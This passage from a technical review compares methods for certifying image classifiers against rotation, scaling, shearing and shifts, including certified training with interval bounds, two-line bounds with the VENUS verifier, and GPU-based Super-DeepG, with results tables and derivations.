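Yang and colleagues used the same architectures as Balunović and colleagues and trained a separate network for each transformation. They ran certification on all 10,000 test images, whereas DeepG's rates come from 100 images. Both rates below are shares of all images tested, with ordinary accuracy on the full test set in brackets. The number of pieces is calculated from the piece sizes that Yang and colleagues list.

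| Dataset and transformation | DeepG: certified (accuracy) | DeepG: time per image | CGT and FGV: certified (accuracy) | FGV: pieces | FGV: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 86% (99.1%) | 19 s | 94.2% (99.1%) | 240 | 0.00045 s |
| MNIST, shift 2 pixels along each axis | 77% (99.1%) | 368 s | 89.8% (99.2%) | 6,400 | 0.009 s |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 34% (99.3%) | 155 s | 92.6% (99.1%) | 3,200 | 0.005 s |
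| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 65% (71.2%) | 78 s | 63.2% (80.5%) | 100,000 | 0.47 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 39% (68.5%) | 19 s | 51.0% (70.1%) | 64,000 | 0.26 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 43% (73.2%) | 163 s | 42.3% (71.3%) | 640,000 | 2.7 s |

On MNIST, the new system certifies more images in every row, and the gain is largest for the four-parameter combination, where DeepG failed to certify most images. The CIFAR-10 results are closer. On the hundred images that DeepG used, CGT and FGV certified 65% for rotation, the same as DeepG, and 49% for the four-parameter combination, compared with DeepG's 43%.

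For CIFAR-10 rotation, the CGT network is also nine points more accurate than DeepG's. Certified training explains only part of this lead, because the same architecture reached 76.7% when Yang and colleagues trained it themselves with PGD and augmentation, compared with 71.2% for DeepG's network. The larger gap between accuracy and certified rate, 17 points, is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues report no attack that would show how many of the correctly classified but uncertified images are actually misclassified at some angle.

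FGV's time per image is roughly proportional to the number of pieces. It processes about 700,000 boxes per second for most of the MNIST experiments and about 230,000 for CIFAR-10. These speeds are averages over thousands of images that share each list of weights, so a user with a single image would not see the same speed. The speedup over DeepG shrinks on harder problems, from 42,600-fold for MNIST rotation to 60-fold in the last row. That row covers only small changes, and doubling the ranges of scaling and rotation would require 2.56 million pieces.

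Rounding errors may also matter for pieces this thin. A CIFAR-10 piece of 0.0002° moves a preimage at the edge of the image by about 0.00005 pixels. Single-precision numbers, the default in the PyTorch library that FGV uses, are about 0.000001 apart at the coordinates of the image's edge, so a rounding error could be around 2% of the movement that the interval is supposed to enclose. Yang and colleagues do not describe any allowance for this.

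### Separating training from precision

The comparison changes the network, the number of pieces and the verifier at once, so it cannot show which caused the difference. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues changed only the training, using four methods to train the same architectures and certifying every network with FGV.

| Training | MNIST, shift 2 pixels: certified (accuracy) | CIFAR-10, rotation 10°: certified (accuracy) |
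|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0% (99.4%) | 0.04% (83.7%) |
| PGD and augmentation | 0% (99.4%) | 38.8% (76.7%) |
| Uniform boxes and augmentation | 82.6% (98.5%) | 46.4% (62.2%) |
| CGT | 89.8% (99.2%) | 63.2% (80.5%) |

Training is essential when the verifier uses intervals. The 0.04% on CIFAR-10 is striking because the widest pixel interval in a piece is typically only about 0.0002, a small fraction of one brightness step. But the intervals grow inside the network because their widths add up in every weighted sum and cannot cancel. If the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to 10, five layers can turn a width of 0.0001 into a width of 10. CGT's loss includes the final bounds, so gradient descent can find weights that keep this growth small.

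CGT also does better than training on uniform boxes, which allow every pixel of a rotated or shifted image to change by the same amount. Yang and colleagues credit the precise geometric bounds. That is plausible for MNIST, where CGT's widest pixel intervals were wider than the uniform ones but its average interval was only a fifth as wide, since most of a digit image is plain background. But for CIFAR-10 rotation, the uniform intervals were 18 times as wide as CGT's widest. Much smaller uniform boxes might have given results similar to CGT's, but the experiment did not include them.

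Tighter bounds also help, and these results do not show that training is more effective. For the same MNIST shifts and the same kind of training (PGD with augmentation), DeepG's linear bounds certified 77% where FGV's intervals certified 0%. Better training raised the rate from 0% to 89.8%. The natural next step would be to combine better training with tighter bounds, since linear bounds did better than intervals even on the network trained with DiffAI and augmentation.

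The number of pieces also matters. For MNIST rotation, FGV used 240 pieces and DeepG used ten. With sixty pieces, DeepG did better than FGV, but that run took Cohen and colleagues three and a half minutes per image on a slower machine. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, if one is free to train the network, certified training with intervals gives rates comparable to those of precise bounds with a tiny fraction of the computation.

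### Tiny ImageNet

The low computational demands allowed Yang and colleagues to try larger images. They used 56 × 56 pixel crops from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, and a much larger residual network, WideResNet.

| Transformation | CNN7: certified (accuracy) | WideResNet: certified (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Shearing 2% | 18.7% (27.3%) | 25.7% (35.5%) |
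| Scaling 2% | 15.2% (26.1%) | 21.3% (33.1%) |
| Rotation 5° | 13.1% (26.0%) | 17.4% (32.2%) |

Certifying one image for rotation took 0.3 seconds on CNN7 and one second on WideResNet, with 10,000 pieces each. Both networks are certified on about half of the images they classify correctly. The larger network has higher accuracy and higher certified accuracy, so the method benefits from network size, though training the larger network took four high-end GPUs.

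The main limitation is accuracy. A network that mislabels two thirds of ordinary images is of little practical use, no matter how many of its correct answers are certified. The Tiny ImageNet network that Cohen and colleagues took from the verification competition had no geometric training and classified 59 of 100 images correctly. Yang and colleagues instead cite earlier networks of the same two architectures, which were trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 1/255 and reached accuracies of only 21.6% and 27.8%. Geometric certified training therefore reduces accuracy less than the usual kind does.

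### Steering angles

Yang and colleagues also applied the method to a network that predicts a steering angle from a 66 × 200 pixel road image in the Udacity self-driving dataset. Because the output is an angle rather than a class label, the goal is to prove that the prediction stays close to the true angle when the image is rotated by up to 2° either way.

FGV gives a lower and an upper bound on the predicted angle, and the worst-case term in the training loss becomes the average of their squared distances from the true angle. Minimising this term moves both bounds towards the true angle, which narrows the range between them. The certified error in the table is the mean error at whichever end of the certified range is further from the true angle.

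| Training | Ordinary error | Certified error | Width of the certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

The first network's certified range covers all the angles from −90° to 90°, so the interval bounds give no information about it, and the fall from 97.56° to 8.05° doesn't show that it steers wildly when the image tilts. The bounds are informative for the CGT network, whose certified error is almost exactly its ordinary error plus half the width of the range. Most of the remaining 8.05° is therefore the network's error on unrotated images.

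CGT also reduced the ordinary error compared with augmentation alone, which it did not do on most of the classification tasks. Yang and colleagues explain the reduction by overfitting, meaning that the network had fitted peculiarities of the training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to prevent overfitting, reduced the ordinary error even more but hardly changed the certified error.

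Bounding the steering angle for single images is not enough to prove that a car will drive safely. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied how the two are related in a driving simulator with fog, darkness and low sun. From the lane width and the car's motion, they calculated that the car could tolerate a sustained steering error of about 0.84° at 20 miles per hour. This limit depends on the car, the speed and a reaction time fitted to one road, so it cannot be compared directly with the 5.43° above. They also made their networks easier to verify in a different way, by training small networks to imitate a larger one. With the same number of neurons, deeper networks had certified ranges 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower ones.

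### Networks that cannot be retrained

CGT cannot help someone who must certify a network without retraining it, such as an outside assessor or a company whose product is already in use. FGV alone is a poor substitute. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 rotation network, it certified at most 23% of images, however finely Cohen and colleagues split the range. Even a developer who can retrain has to choose the transformation before training.

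Retraining only part of a network is a possible compromise. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, did this for robots whose cameras may shift slightly. They left the large image-processing part unchanged because bounds propagated through it would be too loose. To keep the output range narrow, they trained only the small part that chooses the robot's movements. They estimated the effect of camera shifts on the unchanged part from samples, so their final guarantee is probabilistic.

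## Piecewise-linear bounds and an exact verifier

If a network cannot be retrained, the remaining options are tighter constraints, a stronger verifier and finer splitting. Batten and colleagues chose the first two. They kept DeepG's method of fitting lines to samples but allowed several lines on each side of a pixel function, and they replaced DeepPoly with VENUS, a complete verifier.

With $q$ lines on each side, the bounds on a pixel function $p$ are

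$$\max_{j=1,\dots,q}\bigl(\underline w_j\cdot\kappa+\underline b_j\bigr)\;\le\; p(\kappa)\;\le\;\min_{j=1,\dots,q}\bigl(\overline w_j\cdot\kappa+\overline b_j\bigr).$$

Each line must be a valid bound over the whole parameter range, so the tightest bounds at any κ are the highest lower line and the lowest upper line. With $q=1$, these are DeepG's bounds.

For the function $|t|$ with $t$ between −1 and 1, the best single upper line is the constant 1, which joins the two endpoints. The best single lower line passes through the origin, so its average height is 0 whatever its slope. The area between the upper and lower lines is therefore 2. Using two lower lines, $t$ and $-t$, reduces the area to 1, because the larger of the two is exactly $|t|$.

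### What extra lines cannot remove

Each inequality restricts the points to one side of a line, which is a convex half-plane. The points that satisfy all the inequalities form the intersection of these half-planes, which is also convex. The same is true in higher dimensions, with all the pixels and parameters together.

Convexity also limits the method. The lower bound is a maximum of linear functions, so it is always convex, and the upper bound is a minimum, so it is always concave. An upper bound on $|t|$ over $[-1,1]$ must be at least 1 at both ends and, being concave, at least 1 everywhere between them. The area between the upper bound and $|t|$ is therefore at least 1, however many lines we add.

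In general, the bounds approach the convex hull of the curve as lines are added. The hull is the intersection of all half-planes that contain the curve, and each new line can add one of these half-planes. The bounds cannot be tighter than the hull, because any half-plane that contains the curve also contains its hull.

The same limit appears in a real pixel function when the pixel at (4, 0) is rotated clockwise by 0° to 30° with black pixels above it. The pixel's value rises and then falls, so its upper bound needs the second line.

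| Bounds | Area for $\lvert t\rvert$ | Average distance for the pixel at (4, 0) | Verifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line per side | 2 | 0.49 | 1 |
| A second line on the side that needs it | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Convex hull | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Range split near the kink, one line per side | 0 | 0.05 | 2 |

Two lines nearly reach the hull in both cases. Splitting does far better because the union of two convex sets need not be convex.

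The method is also limited because it bounds each pixel separately. Suppose two pixels both have the value $|t|$. They are equal in every transformed image, and so in every weighted average of those images. But at $t=0$ the bounds allow one pixel to be 0 and the other 1. Excluding this case requires a constraint that involves both pixels, because even infinitely many lines per pixel would still allow it.

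Batten and colleagues measured the area a second line saves, averaged over all pixels. For rotation, the relative saving grows up to 15°. For scaling, it peaks at a magnification of 1.25. They explain that two lines work best on a curve with one sharp corner. As a curve gets more corners and larger swings, the slopes of the two lines approach each other, because both lines must stay on the same side of the whole curve.

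### Fitting several lines

Ideally, a program would choose all $q$ lines together to minimise the average gap. That is hard because each line counts only where it is the highest (for a lower bound), and where that happens depends on the other lines. Batten and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the parameter range into $q$ parts $\mathcal B_1,\dots,\mathcal B_q$ in advance and solving one linear program for each:

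$$\min_{w_j,b_j}\;\frac1N\sum_{\kappa_i\in\mathcal B_j}\bigl(p(\kappa_i)-(w_j\cdot\kappa_i+b_j)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j\cdot\kappa_i+b_j\le p(\kappa_i)\ \text{ for all } i=1,\dots,N.$$

The sum covers only the samples in one part, but the conditions cover every sample in the range. Otherwise, a line that fits well on the left could rise above the curve on the right, and the maximum of the lines would not be a lower bound. The parts serve only to fit the lines, and the verifier still runs once for the whole range.

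DeepG's five samples from the earlier example show what the second line adds.

| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| DeepG's upper line, $1.02-0.25\varphi$ | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Second upper line, $1.67-1.75\varphi$ | 1.49 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Splitting the samples at 0.4 gives two parts with mean angles of about 0.23 and 0.53. As in DeepG, the linear program for each part returns the edge of the samples' upper hull that lies over that part's mean angle. The left part gives DeepG's original line, and the right part gives the edge through the last two samples. The average gap at the samples falls from about 0.1 to 0.003.

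The quality of the result depends on where the range is divided. Batten and colleagues prove that fitting the parts separately never gives a smaller total gap than the best joint fit, and that it gives an equal one for some division of the range. The proof does not identify such a division, and the paper leaves open how much a poor one increases the gap.

For two lines, they use a rule of thumb that starts by fitting one line below the curve and one above. To place two lower lines, they split the range at the sample where the *upper* line is furthest from the curve. To place two upper lines, they split it where the *lower* line is furthest. This rule finds a single sharp corner well. For $|t|$, the upper line is the constant 1, which is furthest from the curve at the bottom of the valley. In the five-sample example, the lower line is furthest from the curve at 0.4.

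Their appendix suggests that the program used two lines on only one side of each pixel function and one on the other. This loses almost no tightness for the valley or the pixel at (4, 0), but a curve that bends both ways could benefit from two lines on each side.

### Shifting the lines, despite the kinks

The fitted lines are again sound only at the samples. As in DeepG, a search based on Lipschitz constants bounds the worst violation, and the lines then move down or up by that amount. For a lower bound, the violation is

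$$f(\kappa)=\max_{j}\bigl(\underline w_j\cdot\kappa+\underline b_j\bigr)-p(\kappa).$$

This function has a kink wherever two of the lines cross, in addition to the kinks from interpolation. As with a single line, kinks that a path crosses only at isolated points do not affect the bound on the slope.

With two parameters, a path can also run *along* a kink. For example, at zero rotation, the preimage of the pixel at (4, 0) stays on the border between two cells under every enlargement. The proof by Batten and colleagues covers this case with a known lemma, which states that even on a kink, the rate of change in a given direction cannot exceed the steepest rate in that direction among the points where $f$ has a full gradient. A limit computed from the cell interiors is therefore valid everywhere.

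To handle the kinks in the bound itself, they search each line's range separately. Only one line applies within each range, so the slope there is constant. They report that bounding the slope for several lines takes no longer than for one.

The search stops when the largest violation it has found, $\xi^*$, is within a tolerance ε of the true maximum. Shifting the line by $\xi^*+\varepsilon$ is therefore sound, but the published pseudocode returns only $\xi^*$. Batten and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01, so shifting by $\xi^*$ alone could leave a line on the wrong side of the curve by up to 0.01. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) add the tolerance in their reimplementation and check some parameter values that the original omitted from its slope limits.

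### Why the constraints go to VENUS

DeepPoly is a poor match for these bounds because back-substitution replaces each pixel with one line, so it would have to pick one of the two lines and ignore the other. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) introduced VENUS, which turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer program. VENUS accepts any input set described by linear inequalities, so a second line adds just one more inequality per pixel.

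A ReLU with input $x$ between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$ becomes four inequalities with a binary variable δ:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,\delta,\qquad y\le x-l\,(1-\delta),\qquad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

If δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force $y=0$. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force $y=x$, so the program is exact. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe the triangle from the simpler verifiers. The solver starts from these triangles and fixes one binary variable after another until it has ruled out every case or found a counterexample.

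VENUS reduces this search by looking for dependencies, which are pairs of ReLUs where fixing the state of one forces the state of the other. Each dependency rules out a quarter of all the combinations. Botoeva and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST problems with small independent pixel changes, using a network with two layers of 512 neurons. VENUS took 5,953 seconds in total, compared with 13,555 for the plain encoding.

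Tighter pixel constraints can similarly reduce the search by narrowing the range from $l$ to $u$, because a ReLU whose range no longer contains zero needs no binary variable. But each extra line also enlarges the linear programs the solver handles at every step, so it is hard to predict whether a second line will make verification faster or slower.

### Results with one verifier run per image

Batten and colleagues compared one line with two on three MNIST networks from the first VNN-COMP. Two are fully connected, with two and six layers of 256 neurons, and the third has two convolutional layers. They ran VENUS once on each of 50 random test images, without splitting and with a 30-minute limit. VENUS handled both kinds of bounds, so the difference in each row is due to the second line. In each pair of figures below, the one-line result comes first.

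| Network and transformation | Verified | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, rotation 5° | 26% → 28% | 74% → 72% | 0% → 0% | 0.7 s → 3.7 s |
| Two layers, shearing 0.2 | 20% → 26% | 80% → 74% | 0% → 0% | 1.2 s → 12 s |
| Two layers, scaling 1.1 | 24% → 24% | 76% → 76% | 0% → 0% | 1.1 s → 51 s |
| Six layers, rotation 15° | 0% → 2% | 12% → 32% | 88% → 66% | 1,602 s → 1,253 s |
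| Six layers, shearing 0.5 | 0% → 0% | 16% → 68% | 84% → 32% | 1,591 s → 778 s |
| Convolutional, rotation 10° | 20% → 48% | 2% → 0% | 78% → 52% | 1,447 s → 1,044 s |
| Convolutional, shearing 0.2 | 18% → 50% | 0% → 0% | 82% → 50% | 1,548 s → 1,044 s |
| Convolutional, scaling 1.3 | 0% → 10% | 4% → 4% | 96% → 86% | 1,750 s → 1,663 s |

On the convolutional network, adding the second line more than doubles the share of images verified for rotation and shearing, and reduces the average time. For small shifts, which are not in the table, the share rises from 0% to 32%. Most of the gain comes from images on which the verifier timed out with one line. About half of the images are still undecided for rotation and shearing, and most are still undecided for scaling.

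The two-layer network gains little or nothing, and verification takes longer. Batten and colleagues give two reasons for the limited gain. This network is the least robust of the three, so they tested it only on small transformations, for which the pixel functions are nearly linear. They also expect tighter input bounds to help more in deeper networks, where the effect compounds from layer to layer.

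On the six-layer network, the second line adds hardly any proofs but many more counterexamples, which Batten and colleagues count as a benefit. Some of these counterexamples may not be real failures, so they do not measure how often the network fails. In the two-layer rotation experiment, VENUS decided every image with either kind of bound, yet the verified share rose by two points with the second line, so at least one image has a counterexample with one line and a proof with two. If the proof is sound, that counterexample was an image in the looser relaxation that no rotation produces. The shearing row contains at least three such cases.

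### How much comes from the verifier

To compare their method with DeepG, Batten and colleagues used two of DeepG's experiments and the networks that Balunović and colleagues had trained. This time they split the range. They also ran VENUS with single lines, which separates most of the verifier's contribution from that of the extra lines.

| Experiment | DeepG: one line, DeepPoly | One line, VENUS | Two lines, VENUS |
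|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 87.8% | 90.8%, 37.9 s | 92.9%, 28.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 54.2% | 65.0%, 239.5 s | 66.0%, 204.9 s |

On MNIST, the three rates correspond to 86, 89 and 91 of the same 98 correctly classified images, so the stronger verifier adds three images and the second line adds two. On CIFAR-10, the stronger verifier accounts for 10.8 of the 11.8 points gained. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain comes from the verifier. They attribute the second line's small effect to the pieces being so short that the pixel functions are nearly straight over each one. The second line also reduces verification time by 25% and 14%.

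The gain in the middle column comes from both the change of verifier and the constraints that Batten and colleagues added to keep each pixel within its permitted range. They report no run without these constraints, which can tighten the bounds considerably. For example, DeepG's upper line for the pixel at (4, 0) reached 1.79 at zero rotation, and capping it at 1 reduces the average distance between the bounds from 0.49 to 0.32. This example covers a wide range of rotations, and the cap would usually remove less over shorter pieces.

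The percentages in the CIFAR-10 comparison also have different denominators. DeepG's 54.2% is 39 of 72 correctly classified images, but no whole number of images out of 72 gives 65.0% or 66.0%. Both fit a sample of 100. Batten and colleagues either used other images or counted misclassified images as failures. In the second case, the true gain over DeepG would be much larger. The 10.8 points credited to the verifier are therefore uncertain, but the difference between one line and two is unaffected.

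The description of the MNIST experiment is also inconsistent. It gives ten subproblems of 3° each, which cover only 30°, but Balunović and colleagues' experiment covers −30° to 30°, which requires ten subproblems of 6°. Cohen and colleagues take 6° as the correct size. The modest gain over DeepG fits that reading, since subproblems half as wide would probably have helped more. If the experiment covered only 30°, it was an easier task than DeepG's, and the improvement would mean little.

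### One expensive run or many cheap ones

Batten and colleagues propose adding lines to the bounds as an alternative to splitting the range. Splitting requires separate constraints and a separate verifier run for each piece, whereas adding a second line requires only a few more small linear programs and a single verifier run. They consider adding lines much more efficient for tight verifiers such as VENUS.

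The argument depends on a short piece taking nearly as long to verify as the whole range, which is doubtful for a complete verifier. The running time depends largely on how many ReLUs are undecided, and narrower pieces leave fewer of them. If halving the range settled ten more ReLUs in each half, each run would have up to a thousand times fewer cases to check, and the two runs together would easily take less time than one run on the whole range.

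The published times are consistent with this. The MNIST rotation experiment needed ten runs per image and took 28 seconds on average, while single runs for a 10° rotation on the VNN-COMP convolutional network averaged 1,044 seconds, and half of them did not finish. The networks differ, and the first had been trained for rotation, so splitting cannot explain the whole difference.

Botoeva and colleagues provide more direct evidence from another task. They found that splitting the input is very effective when a network has few inputs and ineffective when it has many. On 172 problems from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which has few inputs, VENUS solved 170 with splitting, while an older mixed-integer verifier without splitting solved 6 within the time limit. An image has hundreds of pixels, but in a rotation a single angle determines them all, so splitting the angle resembles splitting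 the input of a network with few inputs.

A single run is more practical when constraints are slow to generate. In tests by Durand and colleagues, their copy of the original program took 88 seconds per MNIST image and 910 seconds per CIFAR-10 image to generate the constraints for one 5° rotation, before any verification. At that speed, splitting the rotation into ten pieces would add a lot of computing time. Splitting is more attractive when constraints and verifier runs are both fast. Cohen and colleagues later certified more of the MNIST images using sixty short pieces with single-line bounds than Batten and colleagues had using two-line bounds.

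A single run should also have a larger advantage when there are several parameters, because splitting the range of each one multiplies the number of pieces. But Batten and colleagues describe their search only for a single parameter. Only one of their experiments clearly combines two parameters, rotation and shearing, and in it they split the range into four pieces.

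## Super-DeepG: the same bounds computed on a GPU

Cohen and colleagues made fine splitting practical in April 2026 with Super-DeepG, which computes DeepG's lines differently. DeepG runs a linear-programming solver for every pixel to fit the lines, and it searches for the worst violation one box at a time, in an order that depends on earlier results. Neither step suits a GPU, so Super-DeepG replaces both with formulas.

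### The best line without a solver

The best lower line must touch at least one sample. If it ran strictly below all of them, raising it until it first touched one would reduce the average gap without putting the line above any sample. Super-DeepG therefore takes each sample in turn and assumes the line passes through it, which leaves only the slope to find.

Let the samples be $(\theta_k, p_k)$ and let the line pass through sample $j$ with slope $A$. It stays below the other samples if

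$$p_j + A(\theta_k-\theta_j) \le p_k \quad\text{for all } k.$$

Dividing by $\theta_k-\theta_j$ gives an upper limit on $A$ for each sample to the right of $j$. For samples to the left the divisor is negative, so the inequality flips and gives a lower limit:

$$\max_{\theta_k<\theta_j}\frac{p_k-p_j}{\theta_k-\theta_j}\;\le\; A\;\le\;\min_{\theta_k>\theta_j}\frac{p_k-p_j}{\theta_k-\theta_j}.$$

If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no valid line passes through sample $j$. Otherwise the average gap decides. With $\bar\theta$ and $\bar p$ for the mean angle and mean pixel value of the samples, it is

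$$\bar p - p_j - A(\bar\theta-\theta_j).$$

For a sample to the left of the mean angle, a larger $A$ makes the gap smaller, so the best slope is the upper limit. For a sample to the right of the mean, the best slope is the lower limit.

The formula printed in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round, as DeepG's five samples show. Their mean angle is 0.38.

| Sample | Slope at least | Slope at most | Best line |
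|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.98) | no limit | −0.90 | $1.07-0.90\varphi$ |
| (0.2, 0.97) | −0.10 | −1.06 | none |
| (0.4, 0.92) | −0.20 | −1.60 | none |
| (0.5, 0.79) | −0.48 | −1.75 | none |
| (0.7, 0.44) | −0.90 | no limit | $1.07-0.90\varphi$ |

Two of the samples allow a line, and both give the same line that Balunović and colleagues got from their solver. The printed rule would need a lower limit for the first sample and an upper limit for the last, but neither exists. The program presumably uses the correct version of the rule, since its certified rates match DeepG's.

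The rule requires 90 slopes per pixel with ten samples, but about a million per pixel with a thousand samples, or nearly 800 million for an MNIST image. A small sample therefore helps even on a GPU, and Cohen and colleagues found no major gain from using more than ten samples, even on pieces of 6°.

With two parameters, such as a horizontal and a vertical shift, the best plane touches three samples. Super-DeepG tries every set of three samples, finds the plane through them by inverting a 2 × 2 matrix, and discards the plane if it rises above any other sample. The matrix contains only differences between parameter values, so each set's inverse can be reused for every pixel. The number of sets grows quickly with the number of samples, from 120 for ten samples to about 166 million for a thousand.

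### A uniform mesh instead of a search

To find how far the fitted line must shift, Super-DeepG cuts the whole piece into $N$ equal cells and evaluates all their centres at once. If the piece has width $w$ and the violation never changes faster than $\mathcal L$, every angle is within $w/2N$ of a centre, so

$$\text{worst violation} \;\le\; \max_i f(c_i) + \frac{\mathcal L\, w}{2N},$$

where $f(c_i)$ is the violation at the centre of cell $i$. To keep the last term within DeepG's tolerance ε, the mesh needs

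$$N \ge \frac{\mathcal L\,w}{2\varepsilon}.$$

In the earlier search on the pixel at (4, 0), the violation of the chord changed by at most 0.0038 per degree over 10°, and the tolerance was 0.005. For these values, the formula gives four cells. The largest violation at their centres is 0.0088, and adding 0.0038 × 1.25 gives a shift of 0.0135. The adaptive search used five boxes and gave a shift of 0.0144.

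Steep pixels need far more cells. The steepest slope that Cohen and colleagues found for rotated MNIST images was 29 per radian, or about half the brightness scale per degree. At that slope, a 1° piece with a tolerance of 0.001 needs about 250 cells, and a 6° piece with a tolerance of 0.0001 needs about 15,000. Most of this work is unnecessary for any one pixel, but the cells don't depend on each other, so the GPU can process them together. Super-DeepG also computes a separate slope limit for each cell, using code that Batten and colleagues published, so a steep stretch in one cell does not loosen the correction in the others.

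Dividing the range of each of $d$ parameters into $N$ intervals gives $N^d$ mesh cells, so the mesh grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 250 intervals per parameter, two parameters need 62,500 cells and five would need about a trillion. The published experiments cover at most two parameters, whereas DeepG had certified combinations of up to five.

### A first layer for the network

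Cohen and colleagues packaged the method as a custom layer for auto_LiRPA, a library that propagates linear bounds through a network. The user puts the layer in front of the classifier, and the combined network takes an angle as input and returns class scores. Semantify-NN also placed the rotation in front of the network, but it bounded the rotation weight by weight. Super-DeepG instead gives the library one pair of lines for each pixel, covering the whole transformation.

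The rest of the proof uses CROWN or CROWN-IBP. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes CROWN as mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly, the verifier that DeepG uses. CROWN-IBP is a variant that needs less computation. It bounds the hidden layers with intervals and uses linear bounds only for the output. With CROWN, both the lines and the verifier are in principle the same as in DeepG, so the certified rates should agree.

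### Equal settings, different hardware

The two systems give nearly the same results. Cohen and colleagues ran both on the networks from Balunović and colleagues, with matching pieces and tolerances. The rates below are shares of the first 100 test images, with misclassified images counted as failures.

| Dataset and transformation | Pieces | Ordinary accuracy | DeepG: certified, time per image | Super-DeepG: certified, time per image |
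|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 60 | 98% | 98%, 210.72 s | 98%, 0.40 s |
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 10 | 98% | 86%, 48.38 s | 86%, 1.14 s |
| MNIST, scaling 2% | 1 | 100% | 98%, 4.25 s | 99%, 0.16 s |
| MNIST, shearing 2% | 1 | 100% | 98%, 4.30 s | 100%, 0.16 s |
| MNIST, shift 1 pixel along each axis | 100 | 99% | 98%, 460.93 s | 98%, 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 20 | 74% | 65%, 2,389.70 s | 65%, 7.58 s |
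| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 2 | 79% | 69%, 248.13 s | 75%, 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing 2% | 2 | 72% | 69%, 278.29 s | 69%, 0.71 s |

Super-DeepG is 527 times as fast as DeepG in the first row and 315 times as fast on CIFAR-10 rotation. These speedups reflect both a new algorithm and new hardware. Super-DeepG ran on a Tesla V100 GPU, while DeepG, which has no GPU version, ran on a 20-core server processor. The times include the verifier, which also moved to the GPU. Cohen and colleagues report no run of Super-DeepG on a CPU, so the effects of the algorithm and the hardware cannot be separated.

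They acknowledge that DeepG was slower on their machine than in its original paper. The difference can be large. Yang and colleagues timed DeepG at 78 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 rotation, with the same 65% certified. Super-DeepG is about ten times as fast as that run, though the settings may have been different. With ten samples instead of a thousand, it takes 1.90 seconds and is about forty times as fast.

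Super-DeepG also certifies more images in three rows, most clearly for CIFAR-10 scaling. Cohen and colleagues expected it to do at least as well as DeepG, because they chose the mesh for the steepest pixel in all the test images. For a pixel a tenth as steep, Super-DeepG's allowance for unseen angles is a tenth of the tolerance, whereas DeepG adds the full tolerance for every pixel. The settings support this explanation, since the three improvements came with tolerances of 0.001 or 0.006 and the rates were identical wherever the tolerance was 0.0001.

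### Sixty short pieces against two lines

The increase in the certified rate matters more than the speed. Dividing the rotation range into sixty pieces of 1° instead of ten pieces of 6° raises the certified rate on MNIST from 86% to 98%, which is the network's ordinary accuracy (first two rows of the table).

Batten and colleagues had tried to improve on the same 86% with tighter constraints and a stronger verifier. Cohen and colleagues could not run the earlier program because it depends on a mixed-integer verifier, so they compared their results with its published figures.

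| Method | Width of each piece | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, VENUS | 6° | 89% | 37.9 s |
| Two lines, VENUS | 6° | 91% | 28.3 s |
| Super-DeepG, 1,000 samples and 14,500 cells | 6° | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Super-DeepG, 1,000 samples and 14,500 cells | 1° | 98% | 8.54 s |
| Super-DeepG, 10 samples and 250 cells | 1° | 98% | 0.40 s |

When the pieces have equal width, using two lines and an exact verifier certifies five more images. Shorter pieces more than make up for that difference, even with simpler bounds and an incomplete verifier. They also allow settings that need much less computation, which is why sixty pieces take less time in the last row than ten pieces in the third.

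The repeated verifier runs that Batten and colleagues wanted to avoid take little time here. In the last row, one piece takes less than 7 milliseconds, including the time to compute its constraints. Their objection to splitting still applies to VENUS, whose runs are much slower.

Super-DeepG's bounds are no better than DeepG's, which also certify 98% with sixty pieces. The extra certificates come from the splitting, which the GPU makes fast enough to be practical. Nobody has published a run of the two-line method on 1° pieces, but on this network it could not certify more than 98% either.

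### Why lines need fewer pieces than intervals

FGV, the fast interval verifier from the work on certified training, also relies on splitting but uses far more pieces, because the two kinds of bound tighten at different rates as the pieces get shorter.

Take a smooth stretch of a pixel function, with a piece of width $h$ centred on $c$. Close to the centre, the function is

$$p(c+t) \approx p(c) + s\,t + \tfrac12 M t^2,$$

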